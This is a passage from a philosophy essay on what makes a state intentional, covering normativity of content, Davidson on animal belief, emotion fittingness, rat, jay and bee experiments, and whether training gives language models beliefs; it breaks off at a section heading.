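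Quus raises a problem for this response too. If our ancestors never met the cases in which two rules differ, both rules would have been equally useful to them. Millikan answered Kripke in 1990 with the example of male hoverflies, which chase females by turning at an angle that depends on how the female's image moves across the eye. She argued that the simple rule explains why past males succeeded, and that an exception for an angle that never came up would add nothing to the explanation. This is plausible for hoverflies, but people did not evolve to do long addition. The pupil's ability to add must get its function from her education, and her teacher has also added only a limited range of numbers.

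Bauer uses a passage by William James to illustrate a different worry. When we call an organ useful, we talk as if survival were a goal that the animal ought to reach, but James thought that only an onlooker could supply such a goal. The fact that some lineages survive and others die out doesn't by itself mean that the survivors met a standard. Bauer argues, however, that there are real norms in nature. If he is wrong, we can't use natural selection to determine what the pupil *ought* to say.

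### Does truth imply an "ought"?

Philosophers who defend selected functions could reply that content doesn't require an "ought". Anandi Hattiangadi holds this view, as do Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss in *Against Content Normativity* (2009). They think a belief can be true or false without anything following about what anyone ought to believe.

In *Emotion, Epistemic Assessability, and Double Intentionality*, Magalotti and Kriegel follow Glüer and Wikforss in distinguishing two senses of "correct" that are easy to confuse. In the descriptive sense, a correct belief is merely accurate, while in the normative sense, calling it correct also commends it. A child may be too short for a fairground ride, but it doesn't follow that she ought to be taller. Similarly, Jane's belief about the weather may be inaccurate, but it doesn't follow that she ought to give it up.

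Magalotti and Kriegel also describe someone who sits in a dark bunker during an air raid and decides to believe that the sun is shining and the birds are singing outside. He has no evidence for this, but believing it may keep him from despair. Perhaps he ought to believe it, all things considered, but that makes no difference to whether the belief is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* distinguishes between norms that result from content and norms that determine it. "Believe only what is true" seems to result from content, because we have to know that Jane's belief is about rain before we can tell whether she has broken the rule. The rule therefore can't be what gives her belief that content.

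Such a rule is also hard to state. "Believe something if and only if it is true" would require Jane to believe every truth, including how many blades of grass are on her lawn. Hattiangadi and Krister Bykvist found that the rule is sometimes impossible to obey. Suppose it has just started to rain and nobody has noticed. Then it is true that it is raining and nobody believes that it is raining. If Jane came to believe this, she would believe that it was raining, so her belief would be false. But as long as she doesn't believe it, she breaks the rule by failing to believe something true.

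The rule "Believe something only if it is true" avoids both problems. But Glüer and Wikforss object that such a rule can't guide anyone. To follow it, Jane would have to find out whether it will rain, and by then she would already have a belief about it. The objection seems right, though a rule that can't help us form beliefs might still be a standard for judging them afterwards.

If these critics are right, the correctness criterion requires only that a state can be accurate or inaccurate. Kripke's point about what the pupil ought to say is then much weaker. His other objections remain, because something must still make the answer 115 false, given what she means.

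### Malcolm's dog

In *Rational Animals*, Davidson (1982) discusses a story that Norman Malcolm told to show that dogs think. A dog is chasing a neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, but at the last moment it swerves and climbs the nearest maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and paws at the trunk. Malcolm thought it obvious that the dog believed the cat had gone up the oak.

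The dog seems to meet the correctness criterion, since its state is wrong about where the cat is. Davidson nevertheless denied that it had any beliefs. One of his reasons was that we can't say whether it believed that the cat went up the oak, up a tree, or up the tree it climbed last time.

In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig (2011) answers with a comparison that Davidson used elsewhere. We can describe the same temperature as 20 degrees Celsius or 68 degrees Fahrenheit, and both are correct. Likewise, several English sentences might describe the dog's state equally well because our concepts make finer distinctions than the dog's.

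Davidson's main argument has three premises:

1. A creature that has desires, fears or other such attitudes must also have beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs must have the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief must have language.

It follows that a creature without language has no beliefs or desires. Philosophers mostly accept that desires and fears need a background of beliefs, and object to the other two premises.

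To defend the second premise, Davidson imagines believing that there is a coin in his pocket and being surprised to find that there isn't. He realises that his earlier belief was false, so he must have the idea of a reality that doesn't depend on what he thinks. He links this idea to language by analogy with *triangulation*, finding an object's distance by looking at it from two places. If he were bolted to the ground, he could not use this method. Similarly, he thinks that one creature alone could not get the idea of how things really are. It needs to compare its view of something with someone else's, and it can do this only if the two communicate. Ludwig notes that Davidson offers this analogy in place of a proof.

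Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, argues that the premises are plausible only if we don't look closely at what "the concept of belief" means. Having the concept could mean understanding that other people may have false beliefs. According to most developmental psychologists, children don't understand this until they are about four, yet a child of two or three can say "I think the ball is under the bed." If these psychologists are right, children have beliefs before they have the concept, and the second premise is false. Other studies suggest that infants understand false beliefs before they can talk. If so, the third premise is false, though Roskies allows that the infants may be attributing something simpler than beliefs.

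Davidson may have meant only the ability to recognise that things are not as one thought. He treated surprise as the mark of this ability, but Roskies points out that infants too young to speak look longer at events that violate their expectations. Davidson could answer that they are merely startled and don't think "I was wrong". But surprise was supposed to show that people who have beliefs must be able to think this, so he would need another way to show it.

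Ludwig doubts that a thinker needs someone else to get the idea of error. He imagines seeing what looks like a man on a hillside, then walking closer and finding a small withered tree. He now has two views of the same scene from different times, and if he has the concept of belief at all, he can use it to conclude that his first belief was false. Even if he did need another thinker, that thinker might be a dog that barks at the wrong tree. Davidson can reject this only by assuming that animals without language don't think, which is what he set out to prove.

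In later papers, Davidson also used triangulation to explain how thoughts get their objects. When someone sees a cow, the causes of her thought include the cow, the light from it, the stimulation of her eyes and events from before cows existed. Davidson suggested that her thought is about the cow because that is where the causes of her response meet the causes of someone else's. Ludwig replies that two people watching the news share many causes of what they say, including the screen, the television signal and the event itself, so adding a second person doesn't identify a single object.

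Looking at effects seems more promising, as it did with Sam's pen. When a farmer wants to milk the cow, her thought leads her to the cow and not to its ancestors. We can learn a lot about what she has in mind without watching her talk to anyone, so Davidson seems too pessimistic in holding that a single creature's responses, however complex, could never show what it was thinking about.

One can reject Davidson's argument about language and still accept the rationality criterion. Roskies observes that many animals pursue their goals sensibly, and she takes this as a reason to credit them with beliefs. Davidson reasoned in the opposite direction, from their lack of beliefs to their lack of rationality. Sensible behaviour alone isn't conclusive, because natural selection could produce it without the animal reasoning at all. It would be better evidence if the dog gave up on the oak when it caught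 the cat's scent at the maple.

### Brandom's commitments

Robert Brandom, in *Making It Explicit* (1994), also makes content depend on other people. He thinks a person who claims something takes on a commitment that others can hold her to. If Sam says her pen is on the desk, she is committed to there being something on the desk. A colleague who sees that the desk is empty can ask her for a reason, and she should give one or withdraw the claim. For Brandom, her claim gets its content from what it commits her to, what would entitle her to make it and what it rules out.

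Brandom contrasts people with a parrot trained to say "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot has a disposition specific to red things, but it doesn't know that they are coloured or that they aren't green, and it can't defend what it said. Brandom concludes that the parrot is not making a claim.

This is a good account of what the parrot lacks, but it doesn't show that other people are needed. Sam might notice by herself that the desk is empty and stop believing that her pen is on it. Malcolm's dog can't make claims either, but its state, unlike the parrot's squawk, guides its behaviour in ways that depend on what it wants.

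Kripke's question also arises for the whole community. Sam's colleagues have corrected only a limited number of claims, and their corrections fit many rules. Brandom answers that we can correct people rightly or wrongly, so the norms don't reduce to what anyone is disposed to correct. His answer avoids the circularity of defining mistakes by ideal conditions, but it leaves the norms unexplained.

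### Fear of a peanut

Emotions can be appropriate or inappropriate too, whereas nobody criticises nausea in this way. Morag (2017), in *The Tracking Dogma in the Philosophy of Emotion*, describes how philosophers pair each type of emotion with a theme, such as fear with danger and anger with being wronged. An emotion is *fitting* when its theme is present. In Magalotti and Kriegel's example, fear of an onrushing truck is justified but fear of a peanut rolling across the floor is not.

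Emotions can be correct or incorrect, which seems to show that they have objects. Magalotti and Kriegel distinguish an emotion's *particular object*, such as a snake, from its *formal object*, which for fear is danger. To find out whether Joe's fear of a snake is correct, we check whether the snake (the particular object) is dangerous (the formal object). If Joe's fear had no particular object, there would apparently be nothing to check.

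Shargel replies that such norms need only refer to what *caused* the emotion, as his rule against taking anger out on bystanders does. He points out that we also blame people in a bad mood for lashing out at us if we did nothing to deserve it. Since he takes moods to lack particular objects, he concludes that such norms don't depend on particular objects.

This answer works well for Susan, but it only covers whom she may take her anger out on. A man who is alone with a rolling peanut has nobody to mistreat, yet his fear is still unfitting. Shargel's answer extends naturally to the rule that fear is fitting only if the thought or perception that caused it was about something dangerous. The man saw a peanut, which is harmless, at least to him. The same rule gives the right answer about the man who heard that an elephant had escaped, since imagining the elephant caused his fear and elephants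 are dangerous.

The rule works less well when a harmless thing merely sets off an emotion. Suppose a woman was in a car crash while a song was playing, and hearing that song now frightens her. The song is harmless and caused her fear, so the rule applies to her as it does to the man with the peanut. But she may well say that she isn't afraid *of* the song.

Mueller (2021) distinguishes responses that are merely caused from responses for a reason. Sunlight merely causes sunburn, whereas a mother's pride in her son's achievements is a response for a reason. We can criticise her pride if his achievements are no reason for it, but it makes no sense to criticise sunburn. If fear is merely an effect, it is hard to see why a harmless cause should make it unfitting. If Shargel says that fear is a response for a reason, his opponents can answer that this is much of what they mean by saying that it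 has an object.

He could instead say that fear is fitting whenever danger is nearby, because fear prepares us for any kind of danger. But suppose a harmless house spider frightens David while his cooker is leaking gas without his knowledge. Danger is nearby, yet we would still tell him he has no reason to be afraid of the spider.

Shargel's best option may be to explain the norm by what fear is useful for. Fear is brief and its causes are usually close by, so being more alert to danger is usually a waste of effort when the cause is harmless. This would explain why we discourage such fears, but it turns the criticism into one about usefulness. Magalotti and Kriegel distinguish calling jealousy irrational because it will ruin a relationship from calling it irrational because all the partner did was smile at a waiter. The complaint about the peanut is of the second kind, and would still apply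 if fearing peanuts did the man some good.

So Shargel can usually tell which fears are unfitting without giving them objects, but he has more trouble explaining what is wrong with them. A different account of fittingness might help him. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin denies that emotions represent things and argues that an emotion's fittingness depends on what the person cares about. This makes sense of another of Magalotti and Kriegel's examples, in which Bob dislikes baseball but is happy that the Red Sox won, because his cousin plays for them. But if his happiness is a way of engaging with their win in particular, it still seems to have an object.

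### When the criteria compete

Normative and behavioural criteria compete if both are meant to define what it is to have an intentional state. Someone who thinks a state is a belief if it influences behaviour in the right way can say that Malcolm's dog has a belief about the cat, because its state sends it to the oak and not the maple. Davidson can agree about everything the dog does and still deny that it has beliefs, on the grounds that it lacks the concept of belief. Watching the dog for longer won't resolve this disagreement unless both sides accept some behaviour as evidence of the concept.

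In most cases, though, we have to use behaviour to find out whether a creature meets a normative criterion. Mistakes are especially informative. When the dog is wrong about the cat, its state produces behaviour that would be appropriate if the cat were in the oak, which it isn't. Shargel accepts that a state can pass his test when its object doesn't exist, so he can count this as an object-specific effect. Someone who holds the correctness criterion can treat the same effect as evidence that the state represents the cat as in the oak, and is therefore false.

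We can also use norms to decide where to look for a mental state's influence on behaviour. To judge whether Susan's anger is justified, we look at what Janet did, which gives us a reason to compare how the anger affects Susan's treatment of Janet and Sue. But we would also look at what Janet did if she were only the cause of the anger, so the norm doesn't show that the anger is about Janet.

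## Beliefs and desires in animals

A hungry rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants a pellet and believes that pressing will produce one. Edward Thorndike's *law of effect*, from the early twentieth century, explains the pressing without beliefs or desires. Under this law, a reward strengthens the connection between a situation and whatever the animal did in it. A rat that has often got food after pressing will therefore press when it sees the lever, even if nothing in its brain represents food.

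Both explanations predict that rewarded rats will press more, so we can't choose between them by watching a rat learn. In *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990), the psychologists Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed two tests to distinguish them. An action expresses a desire for its outcome only if the animal's readiness to perform it changes when the value of the outcome changes. It depends on a belief about the outcome only if that readiness changes when the link between action and outcome changes. Heyes and Dickinson require an action to pass both tests, because a rat that wants a pellet won't press for it without some idea of how to get one. Blaisdell (2008), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, uses the same two tests to separate goal-directed behaviour from habit.

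### Turning rats against their food

Psychologists call the test for desire *outcome devaluation*. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet, and gave them another kind whether or not they pressed. Some rats pressed for sugar pellets and were given ordinary food pellets, and others had the reverse. The experimenters then removed the lever, let each rat eat one of the foods, and injected it with lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. The rats then avoided that food. Finally, the experimenters brought back the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything.

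Rats that had turned against the food they had earned with a lever pressed the lever less than rats that had turned against the free food. Both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for one of the foods, so the difference depended on which food the lever had produced, rather than on illness or a general loss of appetite.

This is an object-specific effect, and we can measure it with a version of D. Suppose rats normally press 10 times a minute, and that pressing falls to 4 when they come to dislike the earned food but only to 9 when they come to dislike the free food (these numbers are invented). Then D = (4 − 10) − (9 − 10) = −5. If D were 0, we would have no reason to say that the rats had been pressing for sugar pellets rather than for food in general.

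The experimenters withheld food during the final test because, if pressing had still produced pellets, the rats could have learned to stop pressing by getting an unpleasant pellet after each press, as the law of effect predicts. Without pellets, the rats had to combine what they had learned about the lever with what they had later learned about the food.

But the lever might have reminded the rats of food that now disgusted them, so that they avoided it without any belief about what pressing does. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues addressed this possibility by giving rats a pole that they could push in either direction. Pushing it one way produced one food, and pushing it the other way produced another. After the experimenters devalued one food, the rats pushed less in the direction that had produced it. A dislike of the pole can't explain this, because the same pole had produced both foods.

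### When pressing stops making a difference

To test for a belief, we need to change how much difference the action makes. The usual measure is

ΔP = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

Suppose a rat gets a pellet 20% of the time if it presses in a given second, and never gets one if it doesn't. The difference between these two probabilities, ΔP, is 0.2. If the experimenter starts delivering free pellets in 20% of the seconds without a press, ΔP falls to 0. Pressing is still followed by food as often as before, so a simple version of the law of effect gives no reason to expect the rat to stop. But a rat that pressed because it believed that pressing produced food should stop, because it now gets just as much food without pressing.

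Rats press a lever less when free rewards make pressing pointless, but free food might also reduce pressing by filling them up or keeping them busy at the tray. Bernard Balleine and Dickinson therefore gave rats two actions that earned different foods, and then delivered one of the foods free as well. The rats cut back mainly on the action that earned the food that was also free, whereas eating or waiting at the tray would have interfered with both actions.

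Some of what animals do to get food fails this test. In 1986 Wayne Hershberger put chicks in an apparatus in which a food bowl moved away twice as fast as they walked towards it, and came towards them twice as fast as they walked away, so they had to walk away from the food to eat. Even after many attempts, they had not mastered this and mostly kept chasing the bowl. They approached the bowl specifically, and approaching food normally gets chicks fed, but this behaviour doesn't seem to depend on a belief that approaching the bowl brings it closer.

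### What habits leave out

In 1982 Adams found that rats could also fail the test for desire. He trained rats to press a lever for food pellets and then devalued the pellets. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less afterwards, but those that had earned 500 kept pressing at much the same rate, even though they too had developed an aversion to the food. Their pressing had become a *habit*, which the sight of the lever could trigger without a desire for the pellets.

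Both groups learned the same movement on the same lever because of the pellets, and their behaviour differed only after the pellets lost their value. This makes habits a better contrast with desire than a headache or an immune response, because a habit controls ordinary behaviour that looks purposeful, and it exists because of a particular reward. If being shaped by pellets were enough to make a state about pellets, the habit would be about pellets as much as the desire is.

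Shea (2008) contrasts the goal-directed system, which responds immediately when a reward loses its value, with a habit system, which changes only after considerable experience of not getting the reward. The two systems also depend partly on different parts of the brain. In 2004 Henry Yin and colleagues damaged rats' dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, before giving them the kind of training that usually produces habits. These rats still pressed the lever less when the outcome lost its value. Apparently they kept their knowledge of the outcome, and the damage stopped habit from controlling their behaviour.

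Rats that press a lever out of habit still have desires. They leave the devalued pellets uneaten, and might well stop performing a less practised action that produced the same pellets. Similarly, someone who sets out for the beach on a Saturday but drives towards her old office out of habit still wants to get to the beach. The devaluation test applies to one action at a time, so a failure shows only that this action does not express a desire for its outcome.

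The amount of training needed to turn an action into a habit also varies. Rats that learn two actions for two different foods can remain sensitive to devaluation after a great deal of practice. In 2018 Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five experiments in which extra training did not make people's actions habitual. Adams's contrast between 100 and 500 pellets therefore applies to his procedure, and we can't use it to tell how much practice other animals would need.

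### What scrub jays search for

Western scrub jays, relatives of the crow, hide food and come back for it later. In a 1999 study, Clayton and Dickinson used this behaviour to test what the birds remember and want. They let jays hide peanuts in some places and dog kibble in others, then fed them one of the two foods until they had had enough of it before letting them recover what they had hidden. The jays searched mainly where they had hidden the other food, even when the experimenters had secretly emptied the hiding places so that the birds could not see or smell the food there.

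The result makes sense if the jays remembered where the peanuts and the kibble were, and wanted one more than the other. If eating had only made them less hungry, they would have searched less both where there were peanuts and where there was kibble. If they had remembered only that certain places held food, they could not have known which places to avoid.

The jays also take account of time. In 1998 Clayton and Dickinson let them hide peanuts and wax worms, which they prefer to peanuts when the worms are fresh. Jays that had learned that worms spoil searched for worms after 4 hours but for peanuts after 124 hours. Other jays, for which the experimenters had always replaced the old worms with fresh ones, still searched for worms after 124 hours. The hiding places were empty during the test, so both groups encountered the same sights and smells, and the difference must come from what they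 had learned about worms.

A rule such as "after a long delay, go to the peanut places" could still explain each search. In 2003 Clayton and two colleagues made this explanation harder to defend. Their jays hid perishable and lasting food in several trays, and only afterwards found out, from some of the trays, that the perishable food went off sooner than they had expected. The jays then changed where they searched in the remaining trays. They had no chance to learn a rule for those trays, so they must have combined an old memory of where the food was with new information about how long it lasts. Adams and Dickinson found the same kind of combination in rats.

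The jay experiments don't test whether the birds believe that searching produces food. A jay could produce the same results by flying to its peanuts as automatically as a chick chases a bowl, provided it flew only to foods it currently wanted. So these studies are better evidence of desires for particular foods, and memories of where they are, than of beliefs about the effects of an action.

### Cues for one food and cues for any food

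Shargel's distinction between general and object-specific influence has a counterpart in the rat's brain. In 2005 Laura Corbit and Balleine taught rats that three sounds signalled three different foods. Separately, the rats learned to press one lever for the first food and another for the second. Neither lever produced the third. The experimenters then played the sounds while the rats could press either lever, but neither lever now produced food.

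Some of the rats had damage to either the basolateral part or the central nucleus of the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion and motivation.

| Rats | Sound for a food that one lever had produced | Sound for the food that neither lever had produced |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No damage | more pressing on that lever | more pressing on both levers |
| Basolateral damage | no selective increase | more pressing on both levers |
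| Central nucleus damage | more pressing on that lever | no general increase |

Each kind of damage removed one effect and spared the other, so the two effects can't be a strong and a weak version of a single process. An animal can be in one state that makes it work harder for food in general and, at the same time, in another that directs it towards a particular food. In the dispute about Susan's anger, Shargel argued that it is simpler to do without an object-specific process when a general one explains the results. Tests for both processes in rats seeking food have found both. This seems to weaken the appeal to simplicity, although it doesn't show that anger also involves both.

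In the specific effect, the sound produces a state that concerns one food and affects behaviour accordingly, but this state is not quite a desire because it doesn't depend on the rat's wanting that food. Peter Holland reported in 2004 that a sound could still direct rats to the matching lever after he had devalued the food. Similarly, an advertisement may still make someone who has eaten far too much chocolate reach for chocolate rather than crisps. We can therefore use an object-specific effect to identify what a state is about, but we have to change the object's value to find out whether the state is a desire.

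### Are the tests too narrow?

The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff objected to Heyes and Dickinson's tests. They argued that nobody can test a hypothesis about a belief by itself, because we can always protect it by changing our other assumptions. They also thought that the tests paid too little attention to an animal's evolutionary history and way of life. In *Cognitive Ethology*, Bekoff and Allen (1997) explain that researchers who study animal minds from an evolutionary standpoint prefer conditions as close as possible to those in which natural selection took place. A chamber with a lever is very different from those conditions.

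Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, replied that they had never claimed a single experiment could be decisive. If an animal doesn't respond to a change, its behaviour may not be intentional, or the experimenter may have changed the wrong thing. For example, Dickinson and G. R. Dawson had studied rats that worked for food pellets and sugar solution while hungry. They found that making the rats thirsty instead led them to favour the solution only if they had previously had a chance to consume both foods while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this would have wrongly concluded that the rats' actions did not depend on desire.

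This reply is sensible, but it limits what the tests can show. The rats had to *learn* that sugar solution is good when they are thirsty, so an animal's failure to respond to a change in value is only weak evidence until we know what it has had a chance to learn.

Allen and Bekoff also questioned how Heyes and Dickinson interpreted animals that keep acting in ways that prevent them from being fed. Hershberger's chicks caught the bowl on about 30% of attempts, and perhaps this was often enough to maintain a belief that chasing works. Heyes and Dickinson answered with a record of one pigeon's pecks over 40 trials. At first, food always followed a small visual signal, and the pigeon pecked at the signal. The experimenters then made any peck cancel the food. The pigeon pecked and got nothing, so the signal no longer predicted food and the pecking died away. Once the pigeon stopped pecking, food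 followed the signal again, and the pecking returned. The pigeon went through this cycle twice.

If the pigeon had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, it should have pecked less after getting food without pecking. Instead, getting food this way started it pecking again. Occasional success can't explain this pattern, so Heyes and Dickinson seem right that no belief about the effects of pecking guided the pigeon. But the pattern does suggest that the pigeon registered whether the signal predicted food. That is also a fact about the world, so the pigeon may have had a belief about it.

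Allen and Bekoff's most interesting objection is that an intentional state might affect behaviour without combining with a desire in this way. For example, a predator may have a "search image" of its prey, and a bee may have a map of its surroundings. Heyes and Dickinson ask how we could know that such a state is about anything for the *animal* if it never makes the animal do what would be rational given its content. Useful behaviour isn't enough to show this, because natural selection also ensures that sunflowers turn usefully. What matters is whether the individual's own psychological processes are rational. Explanations based on natural selection and on individual rationality predict the same behaviour in normal surroundings, so Heyes and Dickinson conclude that we have to put the animal somewhere unusual.

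In 2005 Randolf Menzel and colleagues caught honeybees, released them in a different place and tracked them by radar. The bees first flew the route that would have been right from where they were caught. After searching for a while, many flew straight to the hive, and some flew there by way of a feeding station. Other scientists doubt that this requires a mental map, since the bees may have used the sun's position and the outline of the horizon. But the experiment meets Heyes and Dickinson's demand for unusual circumstances, and it can give evidence about what a bee's state concerns without a lever or devalued food. Heyes and Dickinson's tests are good for belief and desire working together, but too strict for deciding whether a state is about anything at all.

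### Wanting others to climb and wanting them to believe

Even when an animal clearly has some belief or desire, we may not know how complex that state is. Suppose a monkey gives a call and its companions climb trees. The monkey may want them to climb, or it may want them to think that there is a leopard nearby. The second desire is more complex because it is about what others think.

In *How is Cognitive Ethology Possible?*, Bennett (1990) accepted the traditional rule that we should prefer the explanation that attributes less to a mind, if it covers the facts. If a dog is digging for a bone, for example, we shouldn't say that it remembers burying the bone and thinks that buried bones stay put when it is enough to say that it thinks there is a bone there. A year later Bennett had changed his mind about the rule's status. He now held that if two explanations predict different behaviour, we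 should choose between them by looking for that behaviour. On this view the rule is only advice about what to expect, and it is good advice only because most minds on this planet happen to be fairly simple. It may be bad advice about young children, and perhaps about chimpanzees.

How a monkey's companions respond to its call can help us decide whether the caller wants them to climb or wants them to believe that a predator is near. If they always climb, we have no reason to mention their beliefs. But suppose they run, freeze, climb or dig, depending on their situation, and each response is appropriate when a predator is near. Crediting the caller with a separate desire for each situation would be implausibly complicated. It is simpler to say that the caller wants them to respond in whatever way suits the presence of a predator, which comes close to wanting them to believe that there is one.

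In 1990 Bennett thought that evidence of this kind was enough. In 1991 he noticed that all these responses have the same physical result, that nobody gets eaten, and the caller might want only that. He therefore imagined an object that the animals can use in many ways, by eating it, sheltering under it or cracking coconuts with it. If an animal calls when it finds one, and its companions use the information in many different ways, the caller can't be aiming at a single physical result. Information about predators has fewer uses, and Bennett suspected that definitive answers would always require experiments.

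### Habituation, bacteria and trees

Many organisms respond very specifically to things but give us little reason to credit them with beliefs. When something touches the sea slug *Aplysia*, it pulls in its gill. If an experimenter keeps touching the same spot gently, the slug responds less and less, but it still responds fully to a touch somewhere else. Biologists call this decline *habituation*. By the formula for D, the effect of the repeated touches is highly specific. But much of the decline happens because the connections weaken between the sensory cells that serve that spot and the cells that move the gill. We can explain all of this without saying that the slug believes the touch is harmless.

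Plants may habituate too. In 2014 Monica Gagliano and colleagues repeatedly dropped potted *Mimosa* plants, which fold their leaves when disturbed, from 15 centimetres. The plants stopped folding their leaves during the drops. The experimenters then shook the plants to show that the leaves weren't exhausted, and the leaves folded again, though a stronger disturbance might make even tired leaves fold.

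Allen, in *Intentionality: Natural and Artificial* (1995), cites reports that African acacia trees respond to browsing antelope by producing more tannin in their leaves, sometimes enough to kill the antelope. The browsed trees also release ethylene gas, and acacias up to 50 yards downwind increase their own tannin within 5 to 10 minutes. On Millikan's theory, the gas would be about browsing animals, because it helped earlier trees by corresponding to the presence of such animals. Allen points out that if trees have no minds, aboutness in Millikan's sense is not a mark of the mental.

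Some aquatic bacteria contain magnetic particles that align them with the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere the field slopes downwards, so following it takes them into deeper water, away from oxygen, which is poisonous to them. If someone holds a magnet above them, they swim up and die. This seems like a mistake about where the safe water is, so the possibility of error, which was supposed to distinguish representation from mere causation, does not obviously exclude bacteria.

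### Explaining success and tracking things

The philosopher Tyler Burge thinks that appealing to representation adds nothing here, because we can explain everything the bacteria do by their sensitivity to magnetism, the normal connection between the magnetic field and oxygen, and the biological function of avoiding oxygen. De Souza Filho objects that if representation consists of natural facts like these, we can always describe those facts without using the word, and doing so doesn't show that representation is absent.

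His own reason for excluding bacteria is that they lack a constancy mechanism, which would let them respond to the same thing through varying stimuli. He excludes a human hormone for the same reason. The brain releases this hormone when blood becomes too concentrated, and it makes the kidneys retain water. Only one kind of stimulus releases it, just as only a magnetic field turns the bacteria.

A vervet monkey, by contrast, gives its eagle call whether the eagle is near or far, in bright light or in shade. If we describe only the chain of causes from each pattern of light to each call, we miss what these occasions have in common. Saying that the monkey represents an eagle identifies what they share, and lets us predict that the monkey will call when it sees an eagle from a new angle. De Souza Filho also includes honeybees, because they can recognise a source of nectar when the colour or shape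 of the flowers changes.

Like Bennett, he doesn't require the animal to *respond* in many ways. Bennett adds that varied behaviour without varied stimuli would be inexplicable. An animal that sometimes digs and sometimes climbs for food, and usually chooses the right method, must be detecting some difference between the situations.

This proposal draws a reasonable line between bacteria and bees, but the line may be less sharp than it looks. The gut bacterium *E. coli* swims towards sugar by detecting whether the concentration is rising, and it adjusts its sensitivity so that its response to a rise stays much the same over a wide range of background levels. However, the bacterium seems to track a change at its own surface rather than a distant object, which suggests that the important part of the condition is the distance between the animal and what it tracks.

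In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims describes a continuum rather than drawing a line. It runs from weak intentionality, in which internal processes direct an organism towards sensory states that keep it alive, to strong intentionality, which involves concepts that the organism can use even when their objects are absent. He is answering Fred Adams, who holds that only states with conceptual content are cognitive, and that bacteria and plants merely process information. Sims objects that cognitive scientists study many states that lack such content. This is a fair point about what they study, but it doesn't establish where on the continuum beliefs begin.

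Allen suggests a more demanding condition, that the animal can treat its own perceptions as misleading. A thermostat doesn't meet this condition, because it can't distinguish a cold room from a coil bent by hand. Vervet monkeys may meet it. In one study, low-ranking males were gentler with an infant when they could see its mother watching through clear glass than when a metal sheet or a one-way mirror hid her. The mother could see through the mirror, and was more aggressive afterwards towards males that had behaved badly. After a few such experiences, males spent more time inspecting the mirror than interacting with the infant. Allen calls this evidence anecdotal, but it suggests that the males had begun to distinguish being unwatched from only appearing to be unwatched.

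### Crickets, goldfish and cuttlefish

An animal can represent a flower or an eagle without wanting it, so before crediting an insect or a fish with desires, we would like to see it respond to a change in the value of a particular thing.

In 2019 Makoto Mizunami and colleagues taught thirsty crickets that a certain odour went with water. After drinking their fill, crickets with little training no longer approached the odour, but those with much more training still did. This closely resembles what Adams found in rats, but the crickets had learned to expect water after a smell, not to get it by doing something, so the experiment doesn't test for a belief about an action. It also used only one reward, so drinking may have made the crickets less active or less interested in any odour. To rule this out, the experimenters would need a second odour that signalled a different reward, such as sugar.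 If drinking water made the crickets ignore the water odour but not the sugar odour, that would be the effect Adams and Dickinson found.

Some older results suggest that fish may not expect particular rewards. Rats that have been running for a large reward slow down abruptly when it becomes small, often below the speed of rats that have only ever had the small one. In 1967 George Lowes and M. E. Bitterman reduced the reward for goldfish from 40 worms to 4, and the fish went on responding as quickly as before. This would make sense if past rewards had strengthened the response without the fish coming to expect any particular number of worms. But the experiment tested only one species on one task, and it changed the amount of food rather than how much the fish wanted it.

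Pauline Billard and colleagues reported in 2020 that cuttlefish ate fewer crabs during the day if shrimp, which they prefer, arrived every night. When the shrimp came unpredictably, they ate more crabs, and they adjusted again when the experimenters changed the schedule. How many crabs they ate seems to depend on what they expected that evening. The study doesn't show whether the cuttlefish were saving room for shrimp or had learned, over many days, to eat less during the day when shrimp came every night. An experimenter could find out by letting them eat shrimp until they lost interest, just before offering the crabs.

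## Beliefs and desires in artificial systems

If a chatbot recommends a kidney test for one patient but not for another, we would naturally say it believes only one of them is likely to be ill. Chatbots did not evolve, so Shargel's argument from natural selection gives us no direct reason to expect such a belief to affect what a chatbot does. But his criterion also rests on Fodor's point that we can't predict behaviour from a belief without knowing what the belief is about. This point doesn't depend on ancestry, so an observer could attribute beliefs even to Swampman.

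In *Can AI systems have free will?*, List (2025) defends using the same criteria for machines as for people and animals. He thinks we should decide whether a system is an agent with beliefs and goals by asking whether treating it as one explains its behaviour well. A machine's simple parts don't disqualify it, because human cells are mindless too.

### Training in place of selection

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to each word that might come next. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of existing text, adjusting its *weights*, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next word better. They then adjust the weights further so that it is more likely to produce answers that people or other AI systems rate highly.

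Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, argue that training can play the part that natural selection plays in teleosemantics. Training keeps arrangements of weights that reduce errors, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. Mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in whichever direction reduces the error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter, because both processes favour a certain result and so make it meaningful to say that a system is working normally or abnormally.

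This seems right, and it lets us rebuild much of Shargel's argument. Natural selection can favour a mental capacity only through what its bearers do. Training likewise responds only to a model's output, so it does not tend to build up internal states that do not affect the output. The output also has to suit the particular thing it is about. To continue the sentence "The river that runs through Paris is the" correctly, a model needs something inside it that affects what it writes about Paris and not what it writes about Rome. Dretske's rat may be a closer comparison than evolution, since training changes a single system through feedback and involves no reproduction.

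It is harder to tell from training what such a state is about. What is true of Paris and what people write about Paris nearly always coincide, just as flies and small dark moving things do in a frog's pond. When many people write the same falsehood, training on their text favours repeating it. So the state might be about what people write, or what raters like, rather than about the city. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text, as when some grasp of physics helps a model predict the next line of a physics textbook. This is plausible, but it shows only that training could produce such representations, and we have to examine the models to find out whether it has.

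### One hidden number and sixteen answers

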